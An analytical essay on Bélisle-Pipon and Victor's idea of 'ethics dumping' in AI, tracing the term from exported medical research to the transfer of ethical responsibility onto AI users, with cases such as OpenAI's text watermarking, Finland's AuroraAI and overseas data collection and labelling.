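# Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon on ethics dumping in artificial intelligence

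## From exported research to transferred responsibility: what the term means

In research ethics, "ethics dumping" means taking research that ethics committees at home would not accept and carrying it out in a place with weaker rules or oversight. The European Commission introduced the term in 2013, and most published cases come from medicine, such as drug trials and exports of blood samples from poorer countries to richer ones.

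In November 2024 the bioethicist Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon and the philosopher Gavin Victor, both of Simon Fraser University in British Columbia, applied the term to artificial intelligence. Bélisle-Pipon is an assistant professor of health ethics who, according to Health Research BC's profile *Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon*, works in research, clinical and industry settings on the design and rollout of medical AI. In *Ethics dumping in artificial intelligence*, Bélisle-Pipon and Victor (2024) use the term less for research abroad than for the way developers, guideline authors, institutions and regulators pass ethical responsibility for AI systems to users and communities who lack the means to carry it.

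The two uses of "ethics dumping" need separate names. In the export sense, someone takes a questionable practice to a place less able to stop it. In the transfer sense, someone passes the duty to deal with a system's ethical problems to someone else. Both depend on unequal power, but a practice that clearly fits one sense often doesn't fit the other.

### Research moved to where the rules are weaker

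The export sense of "ethics dumping" began as bureaucratic shorthand at the European Commission. The Commission's call for proposals, *Reducing the risk of exporting non ethical practices to third countries*, defined the term as the export of "research practices that would not be accepted in Europe on ethical grounds". It offered about €2 million for a project that would gather case studies and draft a code of conduct. TRUST, an international project that ran until the end of 2018, won the grant. *Equitable Research Partnerships* (Schroeder, Chatfield and colleagues, 2019), written as part of TRUST, credits Yves Dumont, a member of the Commission's team, with inventing the term. TRUST's own page, *The Project*, describes the problem as "the application of double standards in research".

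Schroeder and colleagues name two causes of ethics dumping. Some researchers deliberately exploit people or resources in low- and middle-income countries because their own country would prohibit the work. Others do it unintentionally because they know too little about the place or about research ethics. Weak oversight in the host country makes both problems worse. In one deliberate case, a British researcher bypassed British law by experimenting on wild-caught primates in Kenya. *Equitable research is not rocket science* (Doris Schroeder, 2026) describes another case, in which the motive is harder to judge. Researchers studied Ebola survivors without ethics approval, then asked for it when they realised that they could not publish without it.

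The book is not quite consistent on this point. The chapter that reprints TRUST's code describes dumping as moving research "to circumvent ethical barriers", which fits only the deliberate kind. Bélisle-Pipon and Victor inherit the broader definition, which matters to them because they do not accuse AI developers of bad intentions. Ethics dumping has also continued since the project ended. In the 2026 article *Why values*, Pamela Andanda, a law professor in Johannesburg who helped develop the TRUST code, wrote that it keeps appearing in new forms despite the growing number of codes and checklists.

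For research cases, Bélisle-Pipon and Victor rely on *Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions* (Liao, Ma and Lei, 2023), a review of incidents in Chinese biomedicine. One incident is the study of Golden Rice, a rice genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Guangwen Tang of Tufts University in Boston led the project to measure how well that conversion works, and the US National Institutes of Health approved the research in 2002.

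The Chinese inquiry found that on 2 June 2008 the researchers fed 60 grams of the rice to each of 25 children in Hengnan County, Hunan, out of 80 pupils in the test, Beijing Review (2012) reported. Nobody told the children, their parents or the school, before or during the experiment, that the rice was genetically modified. The story broke in August 2012, when Greenpeace drew attention to the published paper. Chinese reporters then found an email from an official involved in the study, saying he was leaving genetic modification out of some of the parents' documents because it was "too sensitive". NPR's *Golden Rice Study Violated Ethical Rules, Tufts Says* (2013) recounts this and the result of the university's own review. Tufts concluded that the researchers had not explained the rice adequately and had changed parts of the study without approval from its ethics committee, in breach of federal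 regulations. It also found the scientific results valid.

Chinese institutions disciplined three of the co-authors. The American Society for Nutrition retracted the paper on 29 July 2015 because the authors could not document that every parent or child had received the full consent form, according to the publisher's statement in The Ecologist's *Golden rice GMO paper retracted after judge rules for journal*. Liao and colleagues write that each child received 80,000 yuan in compensation. They also write that 72 children ate the rice every day for 21 days, but the inquiry reported that 25 children ate it on a single day. The inquiry's figures are safer to use because they come from the body that investigated.

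The case fits the definition only in part, because the study had federal approval and an ethics committee in the United States. But the researchers ran it abroad in a way that American rules forbade, with vague consent and unapproved changes, and local oversight failed to catch this. A clearer example in the same review is the Italian surgeon Sergio Canavero's plan to transplant a human head. Canavero knew that no country in Europe or North America would allow it and found a partner in Harbin, but China's National Health Commission stopped the trial.

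Other cases stretch the term further. Liao and colleagues count the gene-edited babies of 2018 among China's most influential instances of ethics dumping, yet the scientist responsible, He Jiankui, was Chinese, worked in China and had raised the money himself. He forged his ethics approval and broke Chinese rules. American scientists knew of the plan and did not stop it, and one of them was present when He explained the trial to participating couples. Lei writes in *Chinese scientist He Jiankui* that the consent form resembled a business contract to shield the researchers from liability. The breach was grave, but it is hard to say what anybody exported to China.

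Whether ethics dumping requires an income gap between the two countries is also unsettled, even within research ethics. *Implementation of data protection laws in the European Union and in California* tracked clinical trials after new privacy laws and reported that trials had moved to places with weaker data protection, including wealthy ones such as Hong Kong. The study could not prove that the laws caused the move, but it suggested widening the definition to any country with insufficient protections, rich or poor.

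### The comparison with dumping in trade

Bélisle-Pipon and Victor use commercial dumping to move from the older sense of the term to their own. Following a TRUST report, they describe commercial dumping as predatory pricing, in which a large firm temporarily undercuts local competitors to drive them out of the market. Leisinger and Chatfield (2019), in *Working Together to Make the World a Healthier Place*, give the same account. Bélisle-Pipon and Victor then suggest that ethics dumping is "a more general predatory phenomenon", in which somebody places ethical responsibility where people have no way of building it into their work.

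Trade law defines dumping differently. According to the World Trade Organization's *Anti-dumping* page, a company dumps a product when it exports it at a price below the one it normally charges at home. It need not intend to ruin anyone. UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, explains that an importing country may impose duties when dumping injures its domestic producers. International rules condemn dumping that causes such injury but do not prohibit it. Buyers, meanwhile, get cheaper goods, at least for a while. Ethics dumping instead harms the people on the receiving end, and it can happen where there is no local competitor.

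The legal definition of dumping fits the export sense of ethics dumping better than the predatory definition does. A firm that charges less abroad than at home resembles a researcher who applies a lower ethical standard abroad than at home, and both are judged against what they do at home. The transfer sense doesn't depend on that comparison, because a developer may treat users in its own city exactly as it treats users on another continent, and burden both. It shares with dumping only the everyday idea of a strong party unloading something on a weaker one. That idea is a fair description of what Bélisle-Pipon and Victor have in mind, but it gives their argument no support from economics or trade law.

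The generalisation also changes what is dumped. In trade it is a product, in research it is a practice, and in their version it is responsibility.

### What changes in the transfer sense

Bélisle-Pipon and Victor write that research dumping typically involves physically relocating a study, whereas AI ethics dumping spreads ethical burdens digitally and globally. They call the places that receive these burdens host environments, meaning the institutions, communities or countries where people use an AI system.

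| | Export sense | Transfer sense |
|---|---|---|
| What moves | A research practice, along with its risks | Responsibility for the ethical effects of an AI system |
| Who moves it | Researchers and their sponsors | Developers, guideline authors, institutions, regulators |
| Who bears it | Research participants and their communities, as subjects | Users and host environments, as the people who must cope with the system and answer for it |
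| Must it cross a border? | Normally yes | No |

The last row means that the concept applies far beyond relations between rich and poor countries. One of their examples is a Finnish government programme for people in Finland, and another concerns hospitals and their own staff. The concept overlaps only partly with sending AI data work abroad, which is much closer to the export sense and which they do not analyse.

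A less visible difference concerns ethical standards. Critics of exported research usually complain that researchers went abroad without applying the protections required at home. In the transfer sense, the standards themselves are exported. Distant experts write norms into software and guidelines, and people who had no say in them must then uphold them. Bélisle-Pipon and Victor present this as something the research concept already covers, and in their introduction they even describe ethics dumping as the export of "ethical guidelines and governance". Schroeder and colleagues do not define it that way. TRUST's work does give the reading some support, since Article 8 of its code warns researchers against treating a study as a mission to impose different ethical values. But that article concerns respect for local customs, and most of the theory of misplaced responsibility is new.

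### The argument and its premises

Bélisle-Pipon and Victor do not number their premises. Put in order, they come to this:

1. AI systems carry embedded values, that is, assumptions about what is good, fair or relevant that come from their design and training data.
2. The people who set those values are mostly not the people who live with the effects.
3. Developers, institutions and regulators nonetheless leave it to those who live with the effects to answer for them.
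4. Those people lack the knowledge, power or resources to do so.
5. It is unfair to make people answer for what they had no part in shaping and cannot control.

If all five premises hold, the transfer is unfair. The first four are factual claims that evidence could in principle confirm or refute for a given system, and the fifth is a moral claim. Because the paper is conceptual, Bélisle-Pipon and Victor support the factual premises with examples and other scholars' work, and do not measure how often the pattern occurs.

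The first premise is the most secure, because developers decide which features of a person or a case count, and historical data reflect past inequalities. Bélisle-Pipon and Victor add that users of an opaque system may be unable to tell whether its values differ from their own, which also supports the fourth premise. They support the second premise by arguing that the people who build a system seldom have to manage its consequences where it is used.

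The third premise matters more than it first seems to, because it covers two different situations. In the first, somebody assigns a duty, as when a hospital tells its nurses to supervise a diagnostic tool and holds them accountable for its errors. In the second, a developer may leave out a safeguard and other people suffer the results, but it is less obvious that any responsibility has moved. A patient whom a biased tool misdiagnoses is harmed, but nobody asks that patient to answer for the tool. Bélisle-Pipon and Victor use one term for both situations. Older words, such as negligence, already cover much of the second. The new concept is most useful in the first, where a person who did not cause a problem becomes officially or practically responsible for solving it.

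How far the fourth premise holds depends on the user. A large hospital with lawyers and data scientists can examine a product before buying it, but a rural clinic probably cannot. The same contract could therefore be an ordinary division of labour for the hospital and ethics dumping for the clinic.

The moral premise combines two complaints, that people must uphold norms they did not help write and that they are unable to uphold them. Either can be true without the other. Few drivers helped draft the traffic laws they obey, but hardly anyone calls this dumping, because most drivers can comply. A community might take part in every consultation on a system and still have no means of auditing it. Inability to comply seems the stronger ground for calling a transfer unfair, because of the old principle that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Having no say in the norms makes the transfer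 worse, and is perhaps an injustice of its own, but if it were enough to make a norm unfair, nearly every law and professional standard would be unfair.

### The user's own share

The second premise separates those who set the values from those who live with them too sharply for chatbots and other large language models, which produce text in response to written instructions. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, argue that every instruction, or prompt, also puts values into the output. A user who asks a model to "demonstrate" that a treatment works, and then presents the answer as an objective review of the evidence, has shaped the result and shares the blame for it. In their view, developers, institutions, users and whole societies share responsibility according to the kind of influence each has, though not necessarily equally.

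This corrects any picture of users as mere recipients. Somebody who steers a system towards a misleading answer cannot complain that its maker dumped the problem on them. But the correction applies only to people who do the steering, and the people Bélisle-Pipon and Victor have in mind include patients and welfare applicants about whom someone else consults a system.

Germani and Spitale also concede much of the premise about capacity. They write that no prompt can make up for training data that leave out certain languages or communities, or guarantee a true answer. They ask users to invite uncertainty, check sources and know what a model is bad at, which some users cannot do. Where users lack the knowledge, Germani and Spitale would shift the burden towards better system design, visible sources and means of verification. The two positions are therefore closer than they seem. Users have some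 responsibility, in proportion to what they control, and the people who built and installed the system have a duty to make it possible for them to meet it.

### Telling a fair transfer from an unfair one

Bélisle-Pipon and Victor accept that some transfers of responsibility away from the developer are unavoidable and even necessary, because principles have no effect unless someone on the spot applies them. A doctor, for example, can know the patient in the consulting room in a way the developer cannot. They consider such a transfer acceptable if it comes with adequate support and resources. They also see a harder case, in which the people who ought to take on a responsibility lack the power to act on it. They describe telling justified transfers from unfair ones as a challenge for the whole discussion, and they offer no procedure for doing so.

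Their premises do suggest one. The following test is an inference from their argument, not something they propose, and it consists of three questions about the people who receive a responsibility:

- Did they help to set the norm that they must now uphold?
- Can they meet it, given what anyone in their position could know and do?
- Did whoever passed the responsibility on also give them the means, such as information, training, time, money and the authority to refuse?

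A case is plainly AI ethics dumping if all three answers are negative, and a fair division of labour if all three are positive. Most real cases will fall in between, and for those, the questions should not count equally. A negative answer to the first alone suggests a defect in how the rule was made. A negative answer to the third is the most common failure. It is also the easiest to repair, because a hospital that hands its staff a tool without guidance can still write the guidance and free up the time.

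The second question is the strictest, because if no one in the recipient's position could meet the demand, support will not justify the transfer. For example, an end user can do little about gaps in a model's training data, however much instruction they receive. Responsibility for those gaps has to stay with, or return to, someone who can change or withdraw the model.

None of the three questions applies to the Golden Rice study. The researchers kept both the decision and the information to themselves while the children carried the risk, rather than giving the families of Hengnan County a duty that was too heavy for them.

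## Four groups said to pass responsibility on, and the examples given

Bélisle-Pipon and Victor describe the conduct of developers, guideline authors, institutions and regulators as four "trends", though they give no figures over time. They offer a specific example of each trend except the one about institutions, for which they describe hospitals in general terms.

### Developers and the missing watermark

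Bélisle-Pipon and Victor criticize developers for embedding values in opaque systems, where users can seldom detect or change them. They also doubt the usual answer, "ethics by design", which means building ethical rules into the software from the start. They argue that this gives developers even more influence unless the people affected take part.

Their example is OpenAI's decision not to watermark the text that ChatGPT writes. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that readers cannot see but a matching detector can find. Bélisle-Pipon and Victor write that OpenAI had worked on the feature for about a year and decided against it because almost 30% of surveyed users would be less likely to use ChatGPT with a watermark. Teachers, editors and others outside the company then had to find their own ways to hold users to account.

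That account omits part of the story, which the Wall Street Journal first reported in August 2024. Willison (2024), in *4th August 2024*, quotes the newspaper's summary of the survey. Nearly 30% of users said they would use ChatGPT less "if it deployed watermarks and a rival didn't", a condition that Bélisle-Pipon and Victor leave out. In the same survey, 69% expected cheating detection to lead to false accusations. In a separate worldwide survey for OpenAI, people supported a detection tool by four to one.

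OpenAI gave different reasons in an update of 4 August 2024 to its *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), where it wrote that it was still considering the watermark. It said the method was highly accurate, but anyone could defeat it by translating the text or rewording it with another model. OpenAI also feared that the watermark would stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid, and that even a low error rate would produce many false matches across large volumes of text. The company had put images and audio first because people widely considered them riskier. It did not mention losing customers. The commercial motive comes from internal documents and the technical reasons from a public statement, and both may be true.

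The example also doesn't fit the mechanism well. Anyone could learn from the news that ChatGPT had no watermark, so this was not a hidden value. OpenAI had left out a safeguard, and whether that passes a duty to someone else depends on who has to make up for it.

A teacher who must enforce a ban on AI-written essays is probably the clearest case. The teacher can fairly complain of lacking the ability and the means to enforce it. Recognising ChatGPT's prose is far harder for a teacher than for OpenAI, which can watermark the text and kept its detector private. The teacher's lack of a say in the ban is a lesser problem, since the school may well have written it.

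Willison objects that users had other models to choose from. A determined cheat could switch to a model without a watermark, so a single firm that added one would lose customers and achieve little. This is a good defence of OpenAI in 2024, but also a good argument for a rule that binds every firm, because the survey respondents were reacting to a watermark that a rival lacked.

The European Union now has such a rule in Article 50 of its AI Act, which since 2 August 2026 has required providers to mark AI-generated output in a machine-detectable form, according to InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that providers had until 2 December to make older models comply. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, marks text from its new models worldwide,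 which United Nations University describes as a choice and not a legal obligation.

OpenAI went less far. On 5 October it announced in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) that, within weeks, text from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex would carry a watermark for eligible users in the EU. Business customers using OpenAI's programming interface could turn the watermark on anywhere, but it is not the default outside the EU. The 2024 example is therefore out of date in the EU but still largely describes ChatGPT in the rest of the world.

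Even in Europe, the teacher has gained little so far. Anyone can use the tool for checking images and audio that OpenAI describes in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), but only approved researchers and expert organisations can use its text detector. OpenAI says it limits access because the detector might miss watermarks or give false matches. Rijo (2026) reports the company's test results in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. With the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text, it found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of roughly 150 words and about 95% of passages twice as long. Detection fell to 17% once a quarter of the words had changed.

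Giving every school the detector would create another burden for teachers. At that error rate, a school that checked 2,000 essays written without AI could expect about 20 false matches, and teachers would have to decide whom to believe. A detector helps them only if it comes with guidance on how much weight to give a match.

Some writers object to the watermark itself. The technology blog Daring Fireball complained in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) that the marking works through the choice of words. This complaint fits the argument about embedded values better than the original example does, because here a company builds a norm into the text itself, where writers cannot see it.

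### Guideline authors and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

Most AI ethics guidelines call for principles such as fairness and transparency, which hardly anyone opposes. Bélisle-Pipon and Victor argue that deciding what these principles require in a particular clinic or office falls to practitioners who had no part in choosing them.

Bélisle-Pipon and Victor illustrate this with the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House published in October 2022. According to the Blueprint, "designers, developers, and deployers" of automated systems should give people plain-language notice that a system is in use and explain its results. Deployers are the organisations that put a system to use. Bélisle-Pipon and Victor object that the Blueprint does not specify when the developer owes the notice and when the deployer does.

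This is only partly right. The passage they quote says the notice should name the person or organisation responsible for the system, so the parties would have to settle at least that. The technical companion published with the Blueprint also makes the organisation using a system responsible for publishing its documentation. A gap remains where one party must give an explanation that only the other can produce. For example, a bank might have to explain a refused loan when only the software's maker knows how the score was calculated.

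A more serious difficulty is that the recipients in this trend are developers, who pass responsibility on in the first. The definition of AI ethics dumping requires recipients who lack the means to carry the responsibility, but a large software company and a bank can agree in a contract who writes the notice. Such companies are not obviously shut out of rule-making either, since Bélisle-Pipon and Victor complain that dominant firms steer AI governance.

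Smaller developers have a better claim. In the focus groups of *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers*, one participant said they had so little training in AI ethics that they sometimes did not know what the problems were. Another said they began to think seriously about ethics only when journal reviewers raised it. These comments make it plausible that a small team could fail to meet a duty that a large company would find routine, though they don't show how common the problem is.

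For most of its recipients, then, the Blueprint is an example of an undivided duty, and the main danger is that nobody carries it out. People who never get a notice suffer as a result, but they have received no new responsibility.

The Blueprint was never binding. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, and the Blueprint is now on the archived Biden White House website. EU law divides a similar duty more clearly. Providers must mark AI-generated text, while publishers have a narrower duty to disclose it. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains in *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude's text* that the publishers' duty generally covers only published text that informs people about certain matters of public interest. It does not apply if someone with legal responsibility for the publication has genuinely reviewed the text.

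### Who helped to write the guidelines

Earlier work by Bélisle-Pipon provides better evidence about guideline authors. *Artificial intelligence ethics has a black box problem* (Bélisle-Pipon, Monteferrante and colleagues, 2023) examined what 47 major AI ethics documents from governments, companies, civil society and international bodies disclosed about their methods and about who had taken part.

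| What the document reported | Share of the 47 documents |
|---|---|
| Some form of stakeholder engagement | 38% |
| Involvement of citizens | 9% |
| A method for arriving at its ethical guidance | 15% |

About 18 documents mention consulting outsiders, and about 4 mention citizens. Private companies were the least likely to consult anyone. The researchers did not count it as engagement when a group of organisations left the drafting to its own internal committees. They found that documents with stakeholder engagement offered more comprehensive guidance that was easier to apply.

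The figures reflect what authors reported, and some may have consulted people without saying so. Consultation is linked to better guidance but may not cause it, because an organisation with more time and money could afford both. The study does support the claim that the people who must follow AI guidelines seldom help to write them. It did not measure whether those people could comply, which matters more for deciding whether a transfer of responsibility is unfair.

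### Ethics washing and ethics dumping

Bélisle-Pipon and Victor also write that vague principles can serve as an "ethics buffer", which they equate with ethics washing, and that this buffer leads to ethics dumping. Ethics washing means displaying ethical principles or procedures for the sake of reputation while changing little in practice. Ethics washing and ethics dumping are different faults, though they often occur together.

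A company that publishes a list of principles and then ignores it is guilty of ethics washing, even if it passes no work on to anyone else. A hospital that gives its nurses an unreliable tool and tells them to watch it carefully may be guilty of AI ethics dumping without mentioning ethics in public. An organisation does both when it advertises a principle and leaves people with less power to uphold it.

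Accusations of ethics washing and AI ethics dumping also call for different evidence. An accusation of ethics washing is partly about motive, which outsiders can seldom establish. *Identifying stakeholder motivations in normative AI governance*, a literature review, found that earlier critics who suspected political motives behind AI guidelines had no robust method for showing such motives beyond the guidelines themselves. To show AI ethics dumping, a critic needs to find out who has to do the work and what help they get. This makes it the more useful accusation when everyone means well.

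### Hospitals and the staff who supervise their tools

Hospitals use AI to predict risks, suggest diagnoses, monitor patients and draft replies to their messages. Bélisle-Pipon and Victor describe a "push" to adopt such tools, in which enthusiasm and urgent needs keep people from asking about bias or changes to professional roles. The hospital approves a tool and then makes its staff, and sometimes patients and relatives, responsible for supervising it. Often it provides no usage agreement, guidance, or plan for evaluating or retiring the tool. Even hospitals that assess the risks may prefer filling in checklists to paying for improvements.

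Of the four trends, this one fits the definition best, because an employer assigns a duty to people with less power. It also has the least evidence. Bélisle-Pipon and Victor name no hospital and give no figures for the time staff spend on supervision or the blame they take for errors. Such figures would show whether the problem is widespread or confined to badly run hospitals.

How unfair the arrangement is depends heavily on the tool. A doctor who checks an AI-drafted message can compare it with the patient's record. A nurse who receives a risk score from an opaque model has much less to compare it with, and may discover a mistake only when the patient gets worse. Neither is likely to have chosen the tool, but the doctor can meet the duty if the hospital allows enough time, while the nurse may be unable to meet it at all.

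Clinicians have always supervised equipment they did not design, and their checks protect patients. Somebody at the bedside still has to watch for strange results, and a hospital that dropped this duty to spare its staff would make care more dangerous. But that person need not also answer for a fault that only the hospital or the vendor could have found. A hospital can test a tool on its own past cases and compare error rates between wards, while a nurse sees only a few patients at a time. A fair arrangement would have the nurse report suspicious results and the hospital investigate them.

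### Governance frameworks and Finland's AuroraAI

Bélisle-Pipon and Victor accept that central rules for large AI systems have advantages, such as uniformity and some restraint on companies' self-interest. They object that officials often write these rules without involving the people affected, apply them to very different communities, and leave frontline users with much of the compliance work and legal risk.

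AuroraAI was a Finnish government programme that aimed to use AI to direct people to services for life events, such as starting school or retiring. Bélisle-Pipon and Victor write that its ethics board arrived late and had limited influence. They conclude that the burden of managing ethical problems shifted to the local users and communities "who interact with it daily".

Their main source on the board confirms that it came late. Leikas, Johri and colleagues (2022) write in *Governing Ethical AI Transformation* that the programme set up the board in autumn 2020, two years after the official start and three years after work on the concept began at the Ministry of Finance. Fifteen organisations took part, including universities, ministries, charities and the Lutheran Church. The board held six themed meetings and sent two reports to the programme's leaders. Public projects in Finland treat user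 involvement as essential, but AuroraAI had not put it into practice. This criticism carries extra weight because people from the ministry and from the state digital agency that supplied the board's secretary helped write the article.

On two points, however, Bélisle-Pipon and Victor go further than this source. Leikas and colleagues call it "questionable" whether the board would be able to have an impact, but they do not report that it had little. They also do not describe people using the full system every day. When they wrote, the programme was still building its first platform and recommendation engine, and the more ambitious parts were far off. The burden on users was mostly the board's prediction.

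One of those parts was DigiMe, a digital profile that would draw on a person's health, income, education and social relationships. To use it safely, people would have to understand what it meant to share this data with a network of public and private organisations, and keep track of who held it. The board asked how ordinary people could do this. It also saw a risk that the service would benefit more capable people and leave others behind. The plan as it stood in 2022 does badly on all three questions of the test because citizens had no direct say in it, many could not have monitored the network, and the board was still asking what tools they would get.

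The board also noticed a burden that Bélisle-Pipon and Victor do not discuss. If the system recommended professional help too readily, it could send teenagers with ordinary troubles to mental health services that already had waiting times of weeks or months. Staff there would then have to deal with the effects of a threshold that someone else had set.

The programme's leaders thought it made no sense to ask citizens about the full vision yet, because it might take a couple of decades to realise. Leikas and colleagues reply that the current work was justified only as a step towards that vision, so the public should be able to judge the vision first. Their reply is convincing, particularly as AuroraAI had promised people the opportunity to take part in developing services.

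Vague language made that promise harder to enforce. *Reflections on the human role in AI policy formulations*, a study of national AI strategies, reports that the Finnish strategy treats "human-centricity" as a condition for trust but never explicitly defines it. Leikas and colleagues mention openly expressed suspicions of ethics washing but do not say whether they think these were justified.

Finland is a rich country with strict data protection law, and nobody took the project there to escape tougher rules at home. The case can therefore count as ethics dumping only in the sense of passing responsibility on to others.

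## Data collection, labelling and testing sent to places with weaker rules

AuroraAI stayed in Finland, but much of the work behind AI systems crosses borders. Companies collect data, hire people to label it and test unfinished systems in countries where the rules are weaker or seldom enforced. Bélisle-Pipon and Victor do not discuss these practices, and the best-known arguments about them come from other researchers.

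### A short passage in a 2025 review

Bélisle-Pipon and four co-authors returned to the export sense of ethics dumping in a review, *Ethical issues raised by artificial intelligence and big data in population health* (Couture, Roy and colleagues, 2025). They searched Medline and Web of Science in June 2020 and November 2021, screened 5,173 records and kept 243 articles.

The review discusses ethics dumping in a few sentences under the heading of digital colonialism, in which richer countries or firms take data and value from poorer ones, which get little control or benefit. Nemorin and Bonami (2026), in *AI ethics through a decolonial lens*, describe a cycle in which poorer countries supply the raw material for AI and get minimal returns. Couture and colleagues found concerns that researchers in rich countries might use data collected by colleagues in low- and middle-income countries without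 crediting them, and that health data might go abroad for analysis, leaving the country of origin no say in their use. AI systems trained on data from rich countries and used in poorer ones may also recommend treatments that local clinics cannot provide.

The review calls ethics dumping a "corollary" of digital colonialism. It takes its definition of ethics dumping from a 2020 article by Samuel and Derrick, who give "unethical data processing" as an example of an exported practice. Couture and colleagues add that some people might defend ethics dumping where health care is hard to get. They warn that this could produce a new "medicine for the poor", and point out that most medical equipment sent to LMICs already fails or does not work.

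"Corollary" is too strong a word for the link between ethics dumping and digital colonialism. Ethics dumping involves a double standard, while digital colonialism concerns who gets the control and profit. If a hospital shared its records with full consent and ethics approval, but a foreign company kept all the revenue, that would be digital colonialism without ethics dumping.

The review cites the 2024 paper in a passage on governance but does not connect the paper's transfer sense of ethics dumping with exported data processing. Bélisle-Pipon and Victor use "digital coloniality" to warn about the imposition of uniform norms, not the taking of data.

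Couture and colleagues acknowledge that their review does not cover the spread of generative AI or the EU's AI Act, because their search ended in November 2021. They also excluded books, conference papers and reports. The passage therefore shows that researchers had raised the problem by 2021, but not how common the problem was.

### Testing: Cambridge Analytica in Kenya and Nigeria

Software companies often beta-test a product, giving an early version to real users to find its faults. In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) argue that some organisations do this abroad because the test would be illegal at home or because the other country lacks safeguards. Their main example is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that used personal data to target voters. They write that it developed and tested its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, intending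 to use them later in the United States and Britain. They call this "a clear example of ethics dumping" because the company chose the two countries partly for their weaker data protection laws.

The dates support only part of this account. Nigeria voted before the British referendum and the American presidential election of 2016, so its election could have been a rehearsal for them. Kenya voted after both, so anything the company tried out there could have served only later campaigns.

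It is also unclear whether Cambridge Analytica applied a double standard. If it meant to use the same tools in Britain and America, it did not regard them as unusable at home. It exported the risky early stage, when nobody yet knew what the tools would do. That can still be ethics dumping, provided that British law or opinion would have stopped the trial run. Establishing this would require knowing which methods the company used in Nigeria and which of them British rules forbade, and Mohamed and colleagues do not go into that detail.

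Mohamed and colleagues also apply the idea within rich countries. The data company Palantir tried out predictive policing software in New Orleans without public approval, and New Zealand's government first aimed a system for predicting child welfare risks at Māori families. Both cases fit their definition of ethics dumping, which is exporting harm to vulnerable populations or to low- and middle-income countries. This definition makes the term more useful for describing discrimination, but it weakens the comparison between one country's rules and another's.

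### Health data and the reach of European law

In *Accounting for EU external effects*, van Kolfschooten, Parwani and Perehudoff (2026) argue that strict EU law may be pushing the collection of health data for training medical AI elsewhere. They call this "AI ethics dumping", a term Bélisle-Pipon and Victor use in a different sense.

They first argue that patient data is hard to get in Europe. Hospitals keep records in incompatible formats, and holders of large datasets ask high prices for them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing health data except under listed conditions, such as explicit consent. The AI Act also requires developers of high-risk systems, which include most medical AI, to use high-quality, representative data. Developers can avoid some of these difficulties by collecting data in LMICs, particularly in sub-Saharan Africa, which has large and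 diverse populations and often weaker enforcement.

The EU's AI Act requires good data for systems sold in Europe, but it does not make the consent of patients abroad a condition of sale. EU rules on medical devices require clinical investigations to follow the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's principles for research on people. But a developer who gathers data through a health app may never run a clinical investigation. The rule for medicines is stricter, because a company that relies on trials outside the EU must state that those trials met EU ethical requirements.

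The legal gap is probably narrower than van Kolfschooten and colleagues suggest when they write that developers based in the EU can train models on foreign data without being bound by the GDPR. The regulation covers processing connected with the activities of an establishment in the EU, wherever the processing takes place, so collecting records in Nairobi does not by itself exempt a company in Berlin. The gap is widest when a firm with no establishment in the EU gathers the data and only the finished product enters the EU.

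It is also uncertain whether EU law causes the move. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues concede that secretive development and private data-sharing agreements make its full extent hard to trace. Some of their examples have other causes, as they partly acknowledge. For instance, Facebook launched Free Basics, a service offering free access to a limited list of websites, in more than 20 African countries in 2016, two years before the GDPR took effect.

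Developers can also have a good reason to collect data in poorer countries. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues mention a breast cancer detection tool that worked less well in sub-Saharan Africa than in rich countries. *Using voice and speech data in healthcare*, a review of the ethical and legal issues, describes how people in low- and middle-income countries miss out on both the development and the benefits of such tools. Developers would make that problem worse if they stayed away to avoid being accused of extraction, so the terms on which they collect data matter more than the location.

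Voice technology offers some direct evidence about those terms. For *The epistemic economy of vocal biomarker startups*, Yuhan, Swain and colleagues (2026) interviewed representatives of 11 companies that try to detect illness from the sound of a person's voice. They belong to the circle of the Bridge2AI-Voice research consortium, with which Bélisle-Pipon has also published, but he is not an author of this study. They report that four of the companies collected data in LMICs while aiming to sell in rich countries, though their own table marks five as collecting there. These are four of the 11:

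| Company's home | Where it collected voices | Ethics review | Payment to participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Canada, India | For every study | A few dollars a day in India, "a lot more" in the United States |
| Argentina | 13 places, including Kenya, Ethiopia and Spain | None sought by the company, but partners used their own committees | Meals and transport only |
| United States | Colombia, India, Pakistan, Japan, United States | In some countries and not others | None |
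| United States | Greece, United States | None | None, because the recording was a compulsory part of workplace health screening |

The company with the least oversight collected its data in two rich countries. Its representative asked "So what's IRB?" (an IRB is an American research ethics committee). The Canadian company went to India and sought ethics approval each time. Protection was therefore not always weaker in poorer host countries. The differences in payment are also hard to judge. One representative said that paying participants was not allowed in India, and research ethics committees often limit payments so that poor people do not feel compelled to take part.

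Yuhan and colleagues approached 27 companies, of which 11 agreed to take part. They suspect that companies already in touch with academics and ethicists were more likely to agree, so practices at the other 16 may well be worse.

### Data labelling in Kenya

People often have to sort, tag or rate data before a model can learn from it. Eke (2024), in *Ethics and Governance of Neurotechnology in Africa*, gives OpenAI's outsourcing of this work to Africa as an example of ethics dumping, and repeats the charges of "labor exploitation" and "unethical outsourcing". The work done for OpenAI in Kenya has become a standard example of the problem. *Cognitive sovereignty and neuro-justice* also treats Kenyan data labellers' work as labour that richer countries extract from poorer ones.

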